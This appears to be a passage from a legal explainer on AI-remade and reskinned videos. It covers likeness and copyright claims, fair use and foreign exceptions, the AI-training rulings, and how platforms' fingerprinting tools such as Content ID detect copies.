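American publicity law also depends on whether people can identify the claimant, but the claimant's face doesn't always have to appear. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot wasn't a likeness of the programme's hostess, Vanna White, under California's statute, but let her sue under the state's judge-made law because the advertisement clearly evoked her identity.

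A reskinned video can evoke a creator in the same way, through a costume, a catchphrase or a familiar set. Most creators will find this harder to prove than White did, since she was on national television every night and they may have only a few thousand followers. The claim is stronger if the copy keeps the creator's voice, as it did with Paige Davis, the creator in Tom's Guide whose copier changed only the face. Thousands of her followers reported the video under the platform's community standards without lasting success, but it came down after she filed a formal intellectual property claim.

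Sarah Armstrong-Smith, a cybersecurity expert quoted in AfroTech, thinks copiers deliberately make real people's looks and mannerisms appear synthetic to avoid identity theft or copyright claims. This is a sensible precaution against a likeness claim, but it protects much less against a copyright claim over the underlying video.

New likeness laws may not close the gap either. The Danish bill, which Βλαχάκης says would take effect on 1 January 2027, covers realistic imitations of a person, and a rabbit wouldn't count as one.

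### A guitarist, a dancer, a comedian and a model

The British guitarist Sophie Lloyd found her own playing on a Facebook account with hundreds of short videos of a guitarist called "Mila Vasari". No evidence has emerged that Vasari is a real person. 新京报 reports that at least three of the videos copied Lloyd's, with the same music, movements and facial expressions. Vasari's fingers were sometimes deformed, and her strings didn't always move when she plucked them. The account linked to a page on Fanvue.

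Lloyd's best claim is copyright in the video, if she owns it, because the copies follow her footage so closely. If they also use her original audio, they copy a recording of her playing, so her UK rights as a performer would apply even if her face doesn't appear. She has no claim to the guitar technique itself, because nobody can own a technique. If she is playing another musician's song, the songwriter or publisher also has a claim.

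Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian creator, dances in a suit while holding a teacup. A copy of his dance that replaced him with a rabbit became more popular than the original. Fans told him about it in March 2026. The copier took the movement, the timing and the scene.

Krogstad also has a better claim over the footage than over the dance. A court would have to decide whether his steps were complex enough to count as choreography, and *Hanagami* gives only general guidance on that. He doesn't need to prove the dance is choreography if the rabbit version copies his framing and setting. A likeness claim would be hard to win because a rabbit looks nothing like him, although the suit and teacup might remind some viewers of him.

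Julia Jasunas, an American comedian, found accounts using AI characters to perform her material. She told reporters that viewers might think the invented character wrote it. Comedians post clips to sell tickets, and a joke can take a long time to perfect on stage.

The copies mainly took her words. Copyright protects the wording of a joke but not its premise, and short jokes about familiar subjects get little protection. In a 2017 ruling in a suit against the television host Conan O'Brien, a federal judge in California required near-identical wording for infringement of jokes based on the news. Under that rule, a rival comedian who reworks the idea will usually avoid infringement, but a reskin that repeats the whole routine with every pause won't. She has a further claim if the copy also uses the recording of her performance and she, rather than the comedy club or camera operator, owns that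 recording.

The most-viewed known case, by far, involves the model Riya Ulan. AfroTech reports that an altered version of one of her videos drew more than 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, 47 times as many as the original. It came from a group of accounts showing sexualised digital Black women, 60 of which linked to explicit paid material elsewhere. Ulan's own video wasn't sexual. She said she wasn't sure whether it worried her more that her video was used to promote such material or that people believed the altered version. TikTok has since banned more than 20 of the accounts.

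In Ulan's case, copyright in the footage is again the simplest claim, but the copyright belongs to whoever filmed the video unless a contract or employment rules give it to her. If viewers can still identify her body or appearance, she may also have a likeness claim. The link to explicit material would make the harm more serious and could support other claims in countries that protect a person's dignity or reputation.

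### Remixing with YouTube's permission

Some AI remakes are lawful because the source creator has agreed to them, often without noticing. In spring 2026, Google added its Gemini Omni model to the remix tool for YouTube Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos. According to Digiday's *YouTube's AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy*, a viewer can tap a remix icon under a Short and use AI to rework the video heavily. The result carries a label, a watermark and a link to the original.

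The permission comes from YouTube's terms, under which uploaders give other users a licence that covers derivative works made with the service's own features, including the remix button. Someone who uses the button to replace a dancer with a rabbit may therefore be lawfully making a change that would infringe if they downloaded the same Short and used another company's tool.

The licence doesn't cover downloading the remix and posting it on TikTok, since YouTube's feature doesn't enable that. It also covers only rights that the uploader can grant. If someone uploads the Great Fire video without permission as a series of Shorts, remixing them through the official button doesn't give anyone the original creator's permission. A dancer who appears in someone else's Short may also never have agreed to let AI alter her body in the footage.

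Creators can opt out, but according to Digiday they apparently have to switch off remixing separately for each Short. Donatas Smailys, who runs the creator marketing company Billo, told Digiday that consent you have to withdraw isn't consent. That is a reasonable ethical complaint, but accepting the terms will usually count as consent in contract law, at least in the United States. European consumer law gives courts more room to reject surprising clauses.

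People who use the tool also take some risk. Frank Poe, a lawyer for creators, warned in the same article that nobody can be sure a Gemini remix is free of third-party claims, and that Google offers its users no protection if one arises. A user who posted the remix could then receive a copyright strike, even though they made it with YouTube's own button.

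## When republication is lawful: permission, fair use and other exceptions

People who use YouTube's remix button already have permission. Almost any other remake requires either a licence from the copyright owner or a legal exception. A few videos can be reused without either because they are in the public domain. For example, works that US federal employees make as part of their jobs have no American copyright, so anyone in the United States may dub most NASA footage. American copyright has also expired in films published before 1931.

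### What a licence has to cover

An email saying "sure, use my video" can be a valid licence. American law requires a signed document only for an exclusive licence or a transfer of the copyright. But people can easily disagree about what such a short message permits. A creator who agreed to a repost may not have agreed to a translation, let alone one that uses a clone of her voice.

For a Spanish dub of the Great Fire video, the agreement should cover these points:

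| Term | What to settle |
|---|---|
| Changes | Whether the repurposer may translate, cut, add a new voice, redraw the lips or replace the presenter |
| Languages | Spanish only, or others too |
| Places | Which platforms, accounts and countries |
| Money | Whether the dub may carry advertising, and who gets the income |
| Time | When the permission ends, and whether the dub must then come down |
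| Music and borrowed clips | Whether the source creator can license them, and who replaces them if not |
| People | Whether the presenter and narrator agree to the use of their faces and voices |
| The finished dub | Who owns it, and whether the source creator may publish it |
| Automatic claims | Who releases the dub if a platform's matching system flags it |

The licence also has to come from the copyright owner, because a licence from someone who only reposted a video gives no protection against the person who filmed it. Jukin Media, a company that licenses viral videos, employed eleven people to find promising clips and sign up their makers. Its chief executive told a newspaper that finding the true owners was the difficult part of the business, according to *Equals Three, LLC v. Jukin Media, Inc* (Wilson, 2015), a ruling by a federal judge in Los Angeles.

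### YouTube's Creative Commons option

When creators upload a video, YouTube lets them choose between its standard licence and CC BY, a free public licence written by the nonprofit Creative Commons. Under CC BY, anyone may copy, translate, edit and republish the video, even for profit, without asking.

In return, the repurposer has to credit the creator, link to the original and the licence, and state what they changed. They also mustn't suggest that the creator endorses the new version. For the Great Fire video, a line in the description could read "Spanish dub of [title] by [creator], CC BY, translated and re-voiced", with both links. Someone who leaves out the credit loses the licence and infringes copyright by republishing the video.

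A creator can switch a video back to the standard licence later, but this doesn't cancel the rights of people who have already relied on CC BY. Anyone reusing the video should keep a dated screenshot of the CC BY setting, since the page will no longer show it after the switch.

A CC BY licence covers only rights the uploader owns, so it doesn't cover a commercial song in the background or a film clip that someone else made. It also doesn't give general permission to clone the creator's voice, so a stock voice is safer. YouTube's terms still restrict downloading, so it is better to ask the creator for the file.

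Anyone can also put a CC BY label on a stolen video. YouTube tells creators to use the label only for videos they made entirely themselves or have the right to license this way, but the label doesn't prove that they followed this rule.

Other Creative Commons licences are stricter. TED, the conference organisation, publishes its talks under one that forbids commercial use and changed versions, so a dubbed TED talk on a monetised channel would break both conditions.

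### The four fair-use factors

An American who repurposes someone else's video without permission will usually rely on fair use. The statute names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that can qualify, and it lists four factors for courts to weigh.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The second is the nature of the source work. Copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual work, and unpublished work more strongly than published work, so this factor slightly favours someone who borrows from the Great Fire video, though it seldom decides a case.

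The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), a magazine printed roughly 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of about 200,000 words. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine, partly because those words included the heart of the book, Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon.

The fourth factor is harm to the market for the work or to its value. A court considers what would happen if many people did the same thing, including the effect on the market for derivative works such as translations. It counts only harm caused by the new work replacing the original, so it would not count views lost because a harsh review put people off watching a video.

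Fair use is a defence, so the person reusing the video has to establish it. As YouTube tells its users, only a court can finally decide whether a use qualifies.

### What "transformative" means after *Campbell* and *Warhol*

Courts often ask under the first factor whether the new use is "transformative". Many repurposers wrongly take this to mean changing the video a lot.

The term became central in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about the rap group 2 Live Crew's rude version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court asked whether a new work merely replaces the old one or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". It held that a commercial parody can be fair use. A parody has to borrow from its target to make fun of it, whereas a satire of society can usually make its point without copying a song.

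Lower courts then found fair use in many works that gave borrowed material a new look or meaning. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later based a series of coloured portraits on her picture. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them on a cover, but Goldsmith received nothing.

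Seven of the nine justices ruled for Goldsmith on the first factor, the only one before them. Warhol had changed the photograph, but the foundation was selling a portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine about Prince, and Goldsmith sold her own photographs for the same purpose. The court reasoned that if new expression or meaning were enough, fair use would eliminate the owner's right to derivative works, since every adaptation adds some.

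This is a serious problem for AI remakes. A Spanish voice or a rabbit in a wig changes the Great Fire video's form, but its purpose is still to explain the fire and entertain people. The repurposer needs a different purpose that justifies borrowing this particular video, such as criticising it.

### A reaction video that won

*Hosseinzadeh v. Klein* (2017) is the best-known American ruling on YouTube commentary. Matt Hosseinzadeh made a scripted skit in which his character, Bold Guy, pursues a woman. Ethan and Hila Klein, who run the h3h3 Productions channel, posted a video of about 14 minutes that played clips of the skit and stopped to mock them. According to Midpage's *Hosseinzadeh v. Klein*, they used 3 minutes 15 seconds of the 5-minute-24-second skit, or 60%.

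The Kleins won without a trial. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Matt Hosseinzadeh v. Ethan Klein and Hila Klein* summarises how the New York judge weighed the factors. She called the video "quintessential criticism and comment", so the first factor strongly favoured the Kleins. The second favoured Hosseinzadeh because his skit was fiction. The third was neutral because the Kleins had copied a great deal but needed the clips for their criticism. The fourth favoured the Kleins because nobody would watch their "moment-by-moment commentary and mockery" as a substitute for the skit.

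The judge stressed that she was "not ruling here that all 'reaction videos'" are fair use (Copyhype, 2017). She contrasted the Kleins' video with others that resemble a group of people watching a film together. Someone who plays the whole Great Fire video in Spanish and nods in a corner of the screen has a weaker fair use claim than the Kleins did.

### Why one joke about an iPhone failed

Equals Three made a YouTube comedy show of the same name. In each episode of about five minutes, a host typically showed parts of three viral videos and joked about them. Jukin owned rights in many of the clips and accused Equals Three of infringing nineteen copyrights.

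One Equals Three episode used a video of a crane pulling a milk jug off a bear's head, which the host compared to "fishing with a hand grenade". Another repeatedly showed a groom tripping and falling on his bride, with new graphics and jokes in between. Judge Stephen Wilson found these episodes highly transformative because their jokes made fun of the events in the clips. He accepted the use of the clips' most important moments because viewers wouldn't have understood the jokes without them.

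The exception was an episode called "Sheep to Balls", which showed the first person in Perth to buy an iPhone 6 dropping it in front of reporters. Equals Three said it had used the clip to argue that people shouldn't be first at things and that Apple packaged its phones absurdly. Neither point was about the video, so Wilson held that this episode wasn't fair use.

Jukin also complained of losing licence fees, and pointed to similar shows that paid it, including one in Spanish. Equals Three's producer answered that the Spanish show played viral clips one after another and that its host said very little. Wilson held that a copyright owner can't claim a licensing market for criticism of its own work, but the example shows that a Spanish-language show with little commentary may be the kind that pays for its clips.

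Lawyers and YouTubers have disagreed about how much Equals Three won. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Fair Use, Viral Videos, and Correcting the Record About the Jukin Case* (2016) explains that only Jukin had asked for a ruling on fair use before trial. Wilson therefore refused Jukin's request without entering judgment for Equals Three. The dispute went to a jury, and the parties then settled. Tubefilter's *Ray William Johnson’s Equals Three, Jukin Media Reach Settlement* (2016) reports that, according to an anonymous juror, the jury hadn't considered the episodes fair use.

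That isn't a precedent against commentary, because jury verdicts have no precedential value, as Fox Rothschild's *What Actually Happened in Equals Three v. Jukin Media* (2017) points out. Wilson's reasoning is more useful, but it is only one trial judge's view and predates *Warhol*. He also treated market harm as neutral because neither side had good evidence. The Ninth Circuit has since held, in *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), that the defendant must produce evidence on this factor, so the same lack of evidence would probably hurt Equals Three today.

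### Applying the factors to four remakes

The table applies the factors to four versions of the Great Fire video, all published on channels that carry advertising. American courts haven't ruled on AI remakes like these, so the results are inferences from older cases.

| Version | Purpose | Amount taken | Effect on the market | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Spanish dub | Same as the original | Everything except the sound of the voice | Replaces a translation the creator could publish or license | Not fair use |
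| New narration over the original footage | Usually the same | All or most of the pictures | Competes with the video and with licences for its footage | Probably not fair use |
| Reskin with a rabbit as presenter | Usually the same, unless the rabbit mocks the video | Nearly everything except the presenter's appearance | Competes for the same viewers | Probably not fair use, though a real parody could be |
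| Spanish critique with translated excerpts | Criticism of the video | Only what the criticism needs | Doesn't replace the video | Probably fair use |

The second factor gives each of them the same slight help, because the video is factual and published.

People who put new narration over old footage tend to overestimate how much it helps their fair use defense. In *Los Angeles News Service v. KCAL* (1997), a television station added its own voice-over to another company's film of the beating of truck driver Reginald Denny during the 1992 Los Angeles riots, then broadcast it. The Ninth Circuit overturned a finding of fair use because the voice-over added nothing to what made the film valuable, its clear view of the attack. A new script about the Great Fire over the creator's shots of London has the same weakness.

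The critique is different because its maker needs the excerpts. Suppose a Spanish historian thinks the source video is unfair to the Lord Mayor. She shows four short passages, subtitles them in Spanish and explains after each one what the creator got wrong. Her viewers couldn't follow the argument without the translation. She should still end each excerpt once it has shown what she is criticizing, and avoid using the creator's shots as background footage while she talks about something else.

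### The case for an unlicensed translation

The best argument for the full dub is that it helps people the source creator hasn't served. Millions of Spanish speakers can't follow the English narration, and no official Spanish version exists. They would not have watched the original, so the creator loses no views and may gain fans. Copyright is supposed to spread knowledge, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court treated the public benefits of copying as relevant to the fourth fair use factor.

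Some appeals courts have accepted arguments about access. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit allowed a digital library to give the full text of books to people who couldn't read print because of a disability. In April 2026, the Third Circuit considered a case about UpCodes, a company that had posted building standards online after governments wrote them into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the court found the posting transformative, despite the verbatim copying, because UpCodes was telling people "only what the law is".

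Neither case helps a dubber much. Congress had repeatedly supported access for disabled readers, a market publishers had largely ignored, but it has reserved translation rights for the copyright owner. In UpCodes' case, the public needed the exact text because it was law. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* calls this situation narrow and notes that the evidence could still change the result at trial.

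The lack of an official version doesn't leave the market open to others. The fourth factor covers markets that owners would generally develop or license, and translation is one of the oldest. In *Castle Rock*, the Second Circuit protected the market for *Seinfeld* quiz books even though the owner had shown little interest in it. The Ninth Circuit went further in 2000, in a dispute between two churches. One had stopped publishing its founder's book because its beliefs had changed, and the other printed copies for its own members. The court rejected fair use even though readers had no authorised edition to buy.

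For online video, YouTube's automatic dubbing makes the lost market even easier to prove. The argument that an unlicensed dub brings the creator new fans is even weaker. Equals Three claimed that its show increased views of Jukin's clips but had no good evidence for this, and a creator is entitled to turn down free publicity anyway. If one unlicensed Spanish dub were fair use, dozens of channels could publish their own, and the creator would have little left to license.

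The argument that an unlicensed translation is fair use because no other translation exists is strongest for something like free subtitles on a public-health video whose maker can't be found. A judge might well be sympathetic, but no American appeals court has held this.

To improve access to works, an appendix to the Berne Convention lets developing countries grant compulsory licences for translations, mainly of printed works, for teaching, scholarship or research. The applicant has to wait for a set period and pay the owner. Few countries have used the system, and it doesn't let people publish translations on their own initiative.

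### Why the AI-training rulings don't help

In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that training without permission would often be unlawful.

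Both rulings concerned copying inside a company to build a model. The writers suing Anthropic didn't claim that its model had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that such a claim would be a different case. Meta's model couldn't reproduce more than about 50 words of any book in the suit. A repurposer publishes a translation or a close visual copy of a whole video, and neither ruling supports a fair use defence for that. Even if a dubbing company trained its software lawfully, its customers still need their own rights in the videos they upload.

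On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the first ruling by a federal appeals court on copying to train AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries called headnotes. ROSS wanted to sell a competing service. Its contractors used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 memos, which ROSS used to train its software to match a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions.

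ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court answered that training was only an intermediate step and that both companies used the headnotes to help people find law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best". The same reasoning would apply to someone who runs a video's transcript through a language model before publishing, because the intermediate step doesn't matter much if the finished video serves the same purpose as the source.

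*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Someone repurposing a video who could have filmed London or licensed stock footage would face the same objection.

ROSS had also taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This didn't help its fair use defense, because each headnote was a complete work. Likewise, someone who copies one video from a channel of a thousand has copied a whole work.

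The ruling's reach is limited. ROSS's software didn't write anything, and the company openly wanted to replace Westlaw. The decision binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

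Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did a disservice to fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The criticism matters to people who retell facts, because they rely on being able to reuse plain factual sentences. But it wouldn't justify a full dub, which copies far more than factual sentences.

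### Quotation and pastiche in the EU

The EU has no general fair use defence. Its member states have a list of specific exceptions, and a use that doesn't fit one of them is unlawful, however reasonable it seems. A critique that is fair use in the United States can still infringe copyright in Germany if it targets German viewers.

The quotation exception covers purposes such as criticism and review. The quoted work must already be lawfully available to the public, the user must normally name the source and author, and the quotation can't be longer than its purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice added in 2019 that the person quoting must enter into a dialogue with the work. The Spanish historian's critique fits the exception well. German law also expressly allows her to translate what she quotes if her purpose requires it.

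Parody, caricature and pastiche are separate exceptions. EU member states must allow all three, along with quotation, criticism and review, when users upload videos to large sharing platforms. According to Mondaq, Germany extended them to offline uses. It was unclear how much "pastiche" covered, and some lawyers hoped it would include almost any creative reuse.

On 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled on pastiche in a case known as Pelham II. In 1997, the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds from a 1977 recording by the German band Kraftwerk and looped them throughout a rap song. The European Commission's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) reports that the court left it to the German courts to decide whether the song is a pastiche, but told them what to look for.

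Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) divides the test for pastiche into two parts. A pastiche has to evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and use protected elements of that work in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. It can be a tribute as well as a joke. A court asks whether someone who knows the earlier work would recognise the dialogue, regardless of the creator's private intentions.

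The judgment leaves little room for the usual AI remake. The IPKat reports that the court excluded "concealed imitations of protected subject matter or plagiarism", which describes most reskins quite well, since the copier hopes viewers won't know the source. A plain Spanish dub isn't a pastiche either, because it repeats the video for a new audience without responding to it. An animated version that openly plays with the style of the Great Fire video is more likely to qualify, but the word "dialogue" is vague and national courts will probably apply it differently.

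### Fair dealing in the United Kingdom

Under British law, the use must fall within a listed purpose, such as quotation, criticism or review, reporting current events, or parody and pastiche, and it must be fair. Uses for quotation, criticism and review must also acknowledge the source.

In *Shazam v. Only Fools The Dining Experience* (2022), the court rejected parody and pastiche defences for a company's dinner shows, in which actors played characters from the television comedy *Only Fools and Horses*. The actors performed new scenes, but they mostly borrowed the characters and their jokes so that fans could enjoy them again. A reskin that repeats a comedian's routine with an invented performer does much the same.

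British courts don't have to follow Pelham II, though they can take it into account. The historian's critique would probably be lawful under either system if she names the video and keeps her excerpts short.

### China and Japan

Article 24 of China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission. One is quoting a published work to introduce it, comment on it or explain a point, provided the person quoting names the author and the work. The quotation must not interfere with normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

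The same article contains two exceptions for translation. Teachers and researchers may translate a published work for the classroom or for scientific research, provided they make only a few copies and don't publish them. Publishers may also translate works that Chinese authors wrote in the national common language into China's minority languages, for publication inside China. Neither exception covers a public Mandarin dub of an American video. The second exception would be largely unnecessary if the lack of an official version were enough by itself to make a translation lawful.

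Article 32 of Japan's Copyright Act permits quotation from published works for purposes such as news reporting, criticism and research. The quotation must follow fair practice and stay within what its purpose justifies, and a separate article requires the person quoting to name the source. The act also lets people translate what they lawfully quote.

A 1980 decision of Japan's Supreme Court still influences how judges apply this rule. The artist Mad Amano had added a giant tyre to someone else's photograph of skiers descending a snowy slope, so that their tracks looked like tyre marks. The court held that quoted material must be clearly distinguishable from the new work and subordinate to it, and it rejected Amano's defence because the photograph was not subordinate. Some later judges have used a looser test, but a dub or reskin would be hard to defend under either test because the source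 video makes up nearly the whole work. Japan has no general fair use defence and no separate exception for parody.

### Seconds, percentages, credit and disclaimers

Neither fair use nor infringement depends on a fixed number of seconds. The Kleins lawfully used more than three minutes of a skit, but in *England and Wales Cricket Board v. Tixdaq* (2016), an English judge ruled against the makers of an app on which users shared cricket clips of up to eight seconds. Even a clip that short can show a highlight, such as a wicket. YouTube warns that using just a few seconds of a work can bring a copyright claim.

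Changing thirty per cent of a video doesn't make republishing it fair use. Most people would say Warhol changed Goldsmith's photograph by far more than that, and his foundation still lost.

The legal effect of crediting the source depends on the country. Credit isn't one of the four US fair use factors, but CC BY requires it, as do the quotation rules in the EU, the UK, China and Japan. A repurposer who hides the source to avoid detection may therefore lose a defence.

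Some uploaders paste the text of the American fair use statute under their videos. This has no more effect than writing "no infringement intended", because a judge examines the video rather than its description. Calling an upload "non-profit" or "for entertainment purposes only" isn't enough by itself either. American courts favor noncommercial uses, but they look at what the uploader does, and it is hard to argue that a channel with advertisements is noncommercial.

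Repurposers often point to similar copies that have stayed online for years. The owner may have licensed those copies, not yet found them, or decided not to act.

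## How platforms detect remade videos

Some unlicensed copies stay online only because nobody has found them. YouTube receives more than 500 hours of video every minute, so the large platforms use software to search for copies. The software checks whether an upload contains sound or pictures from a file that a rights holder has registered, not whether the upload infringes copyright. A paraphrased script over new footage can therefore infringe without producing a match, and a lawful review that plays several clips will probably produce one.

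### Fingerprint matching step by step

Platforms compare videos by their fingerprints, which stay similar as long as the videos look or sound similar. Comparing files byte by byte wouldn't work, because saving a video at lower quality changes nearly all its data. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a review of automated content analysis, notes that fingerprinting suits copyright enforcement because pirated copies often contain modifications or added watermarks.

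Detection starts with a reference file. Film studios supply their own, while the tools for ordinary creators use videos the creator has already uploaded. The software then reduces the file to a fingerprint. For the sound, it typically charts which pitches are loudest at each moment and keeps the most prominent points. For the pictures, it takes frames at regular intervals, and a neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, with similar lists for frames that look alike. At one frame a second, the ten-minute Great Fire video would become 600 lists of perhaps 512 numbers each. The platform stores the fingerprint in an index with those of its other reference files.

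When someone uploads a video, the software fingerprints it in the same way and searches the index for similar fingerprints. A common measure of similarity treats each fingerprint, which is a list of numbers, as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the frames have nothing in common.

One similar frame is weak evidence of copying, since thousands of videos show St Paul's Cathedral. The software therefore looks for a run of matches in the same order. If second 30 of an upload resembles second 10 of the Great Fire video, second 31 resembles second 11, and so on for two minutes, the upload almost certainly contains that part of the source video after a new introduction.

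If the similar stretch is long enough and the resemblance strong enough, the software reports a match. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more videos. YouTube doesn't publish its exact settings. Its most powerful matching system, Content ID, can hold an uncertain claim until a person reviews it.

Content ID can also recognise a song in somebody else's performance. It first looks for the same recording and, if it finds none, compares the melody. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, bases this description on a patent by Google employees.

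### What a remake leaves to match

The table shows how much of the original usually remains for fingerprinting to match after each kind of remake. The entries are inferences from how matching works, because neither YouTube nor Meta publishes detection rates for AI dubs or reskins.

| Remake | Pictures | Sound | What fingerprints can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated dub | Almost unchanged | New voice, often the original music | Usually the footage, and often the music |
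| Re-narration over the original footage | Mostly unchanged | New voice | Usually the footage |
| Re-narration with new footage | New | New | Little or nothing |
| Reskin that keeps the background | Partly redrawn | Often the original | The sound, if it remains, and perhaps the background |
| Reskin that redraws the whole frame | Redrawn | Often the original | The sound, if it remains; a visual match is uncertain |

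A Spanish dub of the Great Fire video is easy to match because it keeps every shot. If a major record label owns the background track, Content ID may also detect the music and notify the label, even if the source creator has no access to Content ID. The label may therefore learn of the dub before the creator does.

A re-narration with new footage is the hardest remake to detect. The software can't distinguish a close paraphrase, which probably infringes, from an independent script based on the same facts, which doesn't. The absence of a match therefore isn't evidence that a video is lawful.

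Sophie Burrell recognised a reskinned copy of her guitar video almost immediately, partly from the movements. A fingerprint made from separate frames may miss such a copy because it mainly describes how each frame looks. Software could compare movements instead, since many reskinning tools already reduce a performer to a moving stick figure. But it would also match the thousands of videos in which different people do the same popular dance.

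### Tests of copy detection

Meta has run two public competitions in copy detection. In the first, in 2021, entrants searched a collection of a million images for the originals of edited pictures. In the second, in 2023, they did the same for video, using a large set of clips, most of which contained no copied material. Entrants ranked possible matches by confidence, and a perfect score of 1 meant that every true match ranked above every false one.

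The best entry in the image competition scored about 0.83. In the video competition, the best score was about 0.87 for detecting copies and 0.92 in a separate track where entrants also had to locate the copied segment. These are good results for difficult tests, but the copies contained ordinary edits such as crops, filters and overlaid text. The video competition also took place two years before Alibaba released Wan-Animate, so its scores are weak evidence of how well detectors catch today's reskins.

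A 2025 study by Wenhao Wang and colleagues came closer to the problem, though it used still images. The researchers tried to find the originals of pictures that AI models had reworked from written instructions. Detectors trained on one model's output did badly on another's. The researchers' method worked much better across models and scored about 32 percentage points higher than ordinary similarity matching. New video models appear every few months, so a platform's detector would have to work on output from models it wasn't trained on.

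Arnórsson and colleagues tested Content ID by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. They found the matching technology generally accurate. Content ID flagged about 90% of protected works from major labels but only around 50% of those from other labels.

That gap is more likely to come from missing or unusable reference files than from weak fingerprints. In a 2007 study of similar technology, Google engineers identified about 90% of songs from degraded ten-second snippets and 99.7% from full tracks. Many smaller labels' recordings may have no usable reference file in the system because the labels lack access, can't afford an intermediary or have chosen not to take part. The audit covers only music, but a source creator whose footage isn't in the database has the same problem.

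Even a large company can miss straightforward copies. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that unauthorised film and television uploads on YouTube collected over 250 million views. Many of the films came from major studios, including Disney's remake of *Lilo & Stitch*, which more than 200,000 people had watched there soon after its release in May 2025. YouTube disputed the suggestion that Content ID wasn't working, pointing to the number of videos it flags.

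### Who can use which tool

The best detection tools are for companies with large catalogues.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's Content ID | Approved rights holders and service providers | Sound, pictures and melodies from reference files |
| YouTube's Copyright Match Tool | Channels in the YouTube Partner Program, and anyone who has sent a valid removal request | Copies of the channel's own videos, or of videos already removed at the user's request |
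| YouTube's Enterprise Copyright Match Tool | Rights holders who frequently send valid removal requests | Copies of videos already removed, plus a search of public videos |
| Meta's Rights Manager | Participating rights holders | Videos on Facebook and Instagram that match reference files |
| Meta's content protection | Eligible creators | Copies of their own reels on Facebook and Instagram |

In 2025, only 7,626 organisations had access to Content ID, and 4,454 of them used it. YouTube expects applicants to own exclusive rights to a large amount of material that other people often upload. Smaller creators can use an intermediary, which usually takes a fee or a share of the income. The US Copyright Office has recorded complaints that this arrangement excludes small creators or costs them too much.

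Far more people have access to the Copyright Match Tool than to Content ID. YouTube counted 3,100,335 channels with access to the tool in December 2023, but only 98,503 had used it in the previous six months. In the same period, the 7,791 organisations with Content ID accounted for 99.3% of all copyright actions on the site. YouTube attributes this to the popularity of their songs and films. Automation must also contribute, since Content ID can make claims by itself, while a creator using the Copyright Match Tool has to review each match.

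For each match, the tool shows the other channel, its views, a few frames, the percentage of the upload that comes from the creator's video, and whether only the sound matched. The creator of the Great Fire video would therefore have a good chance of finding the Spanish dub if the creator's channel is in the Partner Program and uploaded the video to YouTube first. If the creator had posted it only on TikTok, the tool would have no earlier upload to compare with the dub.

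YouTube says it limits access because a single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming videos on other channels, including NASA's own. YouTube also found that over 5% of the videos reported through its public removal form in late 2022 were targets of abusive requests, compared with 0.5% or less for removal tools with restricted access. That is a good reason to vet users, but it doesn't help creators with small catalogues and no team when their videos are copied.

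According to Meta's *How we protect intellectual property (IP) rights*, Rights Manager compares videos, including live ones, with files that rights holders supply. Meta also uses Audible Magic, an outside company's service, to match audio.

In November 2025, Meta brought the Rights Manager technology to ordinary creators in a mobile tool called content protection. According to Facebook's *Content protection* (2025), the tool finds full and partial copies of enrolled reels and lets the creator track, block or release each one. Creators in Facebook's payment programme get automatic access if they meet its standards for integrity and originality, and others can apply. At launch, the tool protected only reels that creators had posted to Facebook, though it also searched Instagram for copies.

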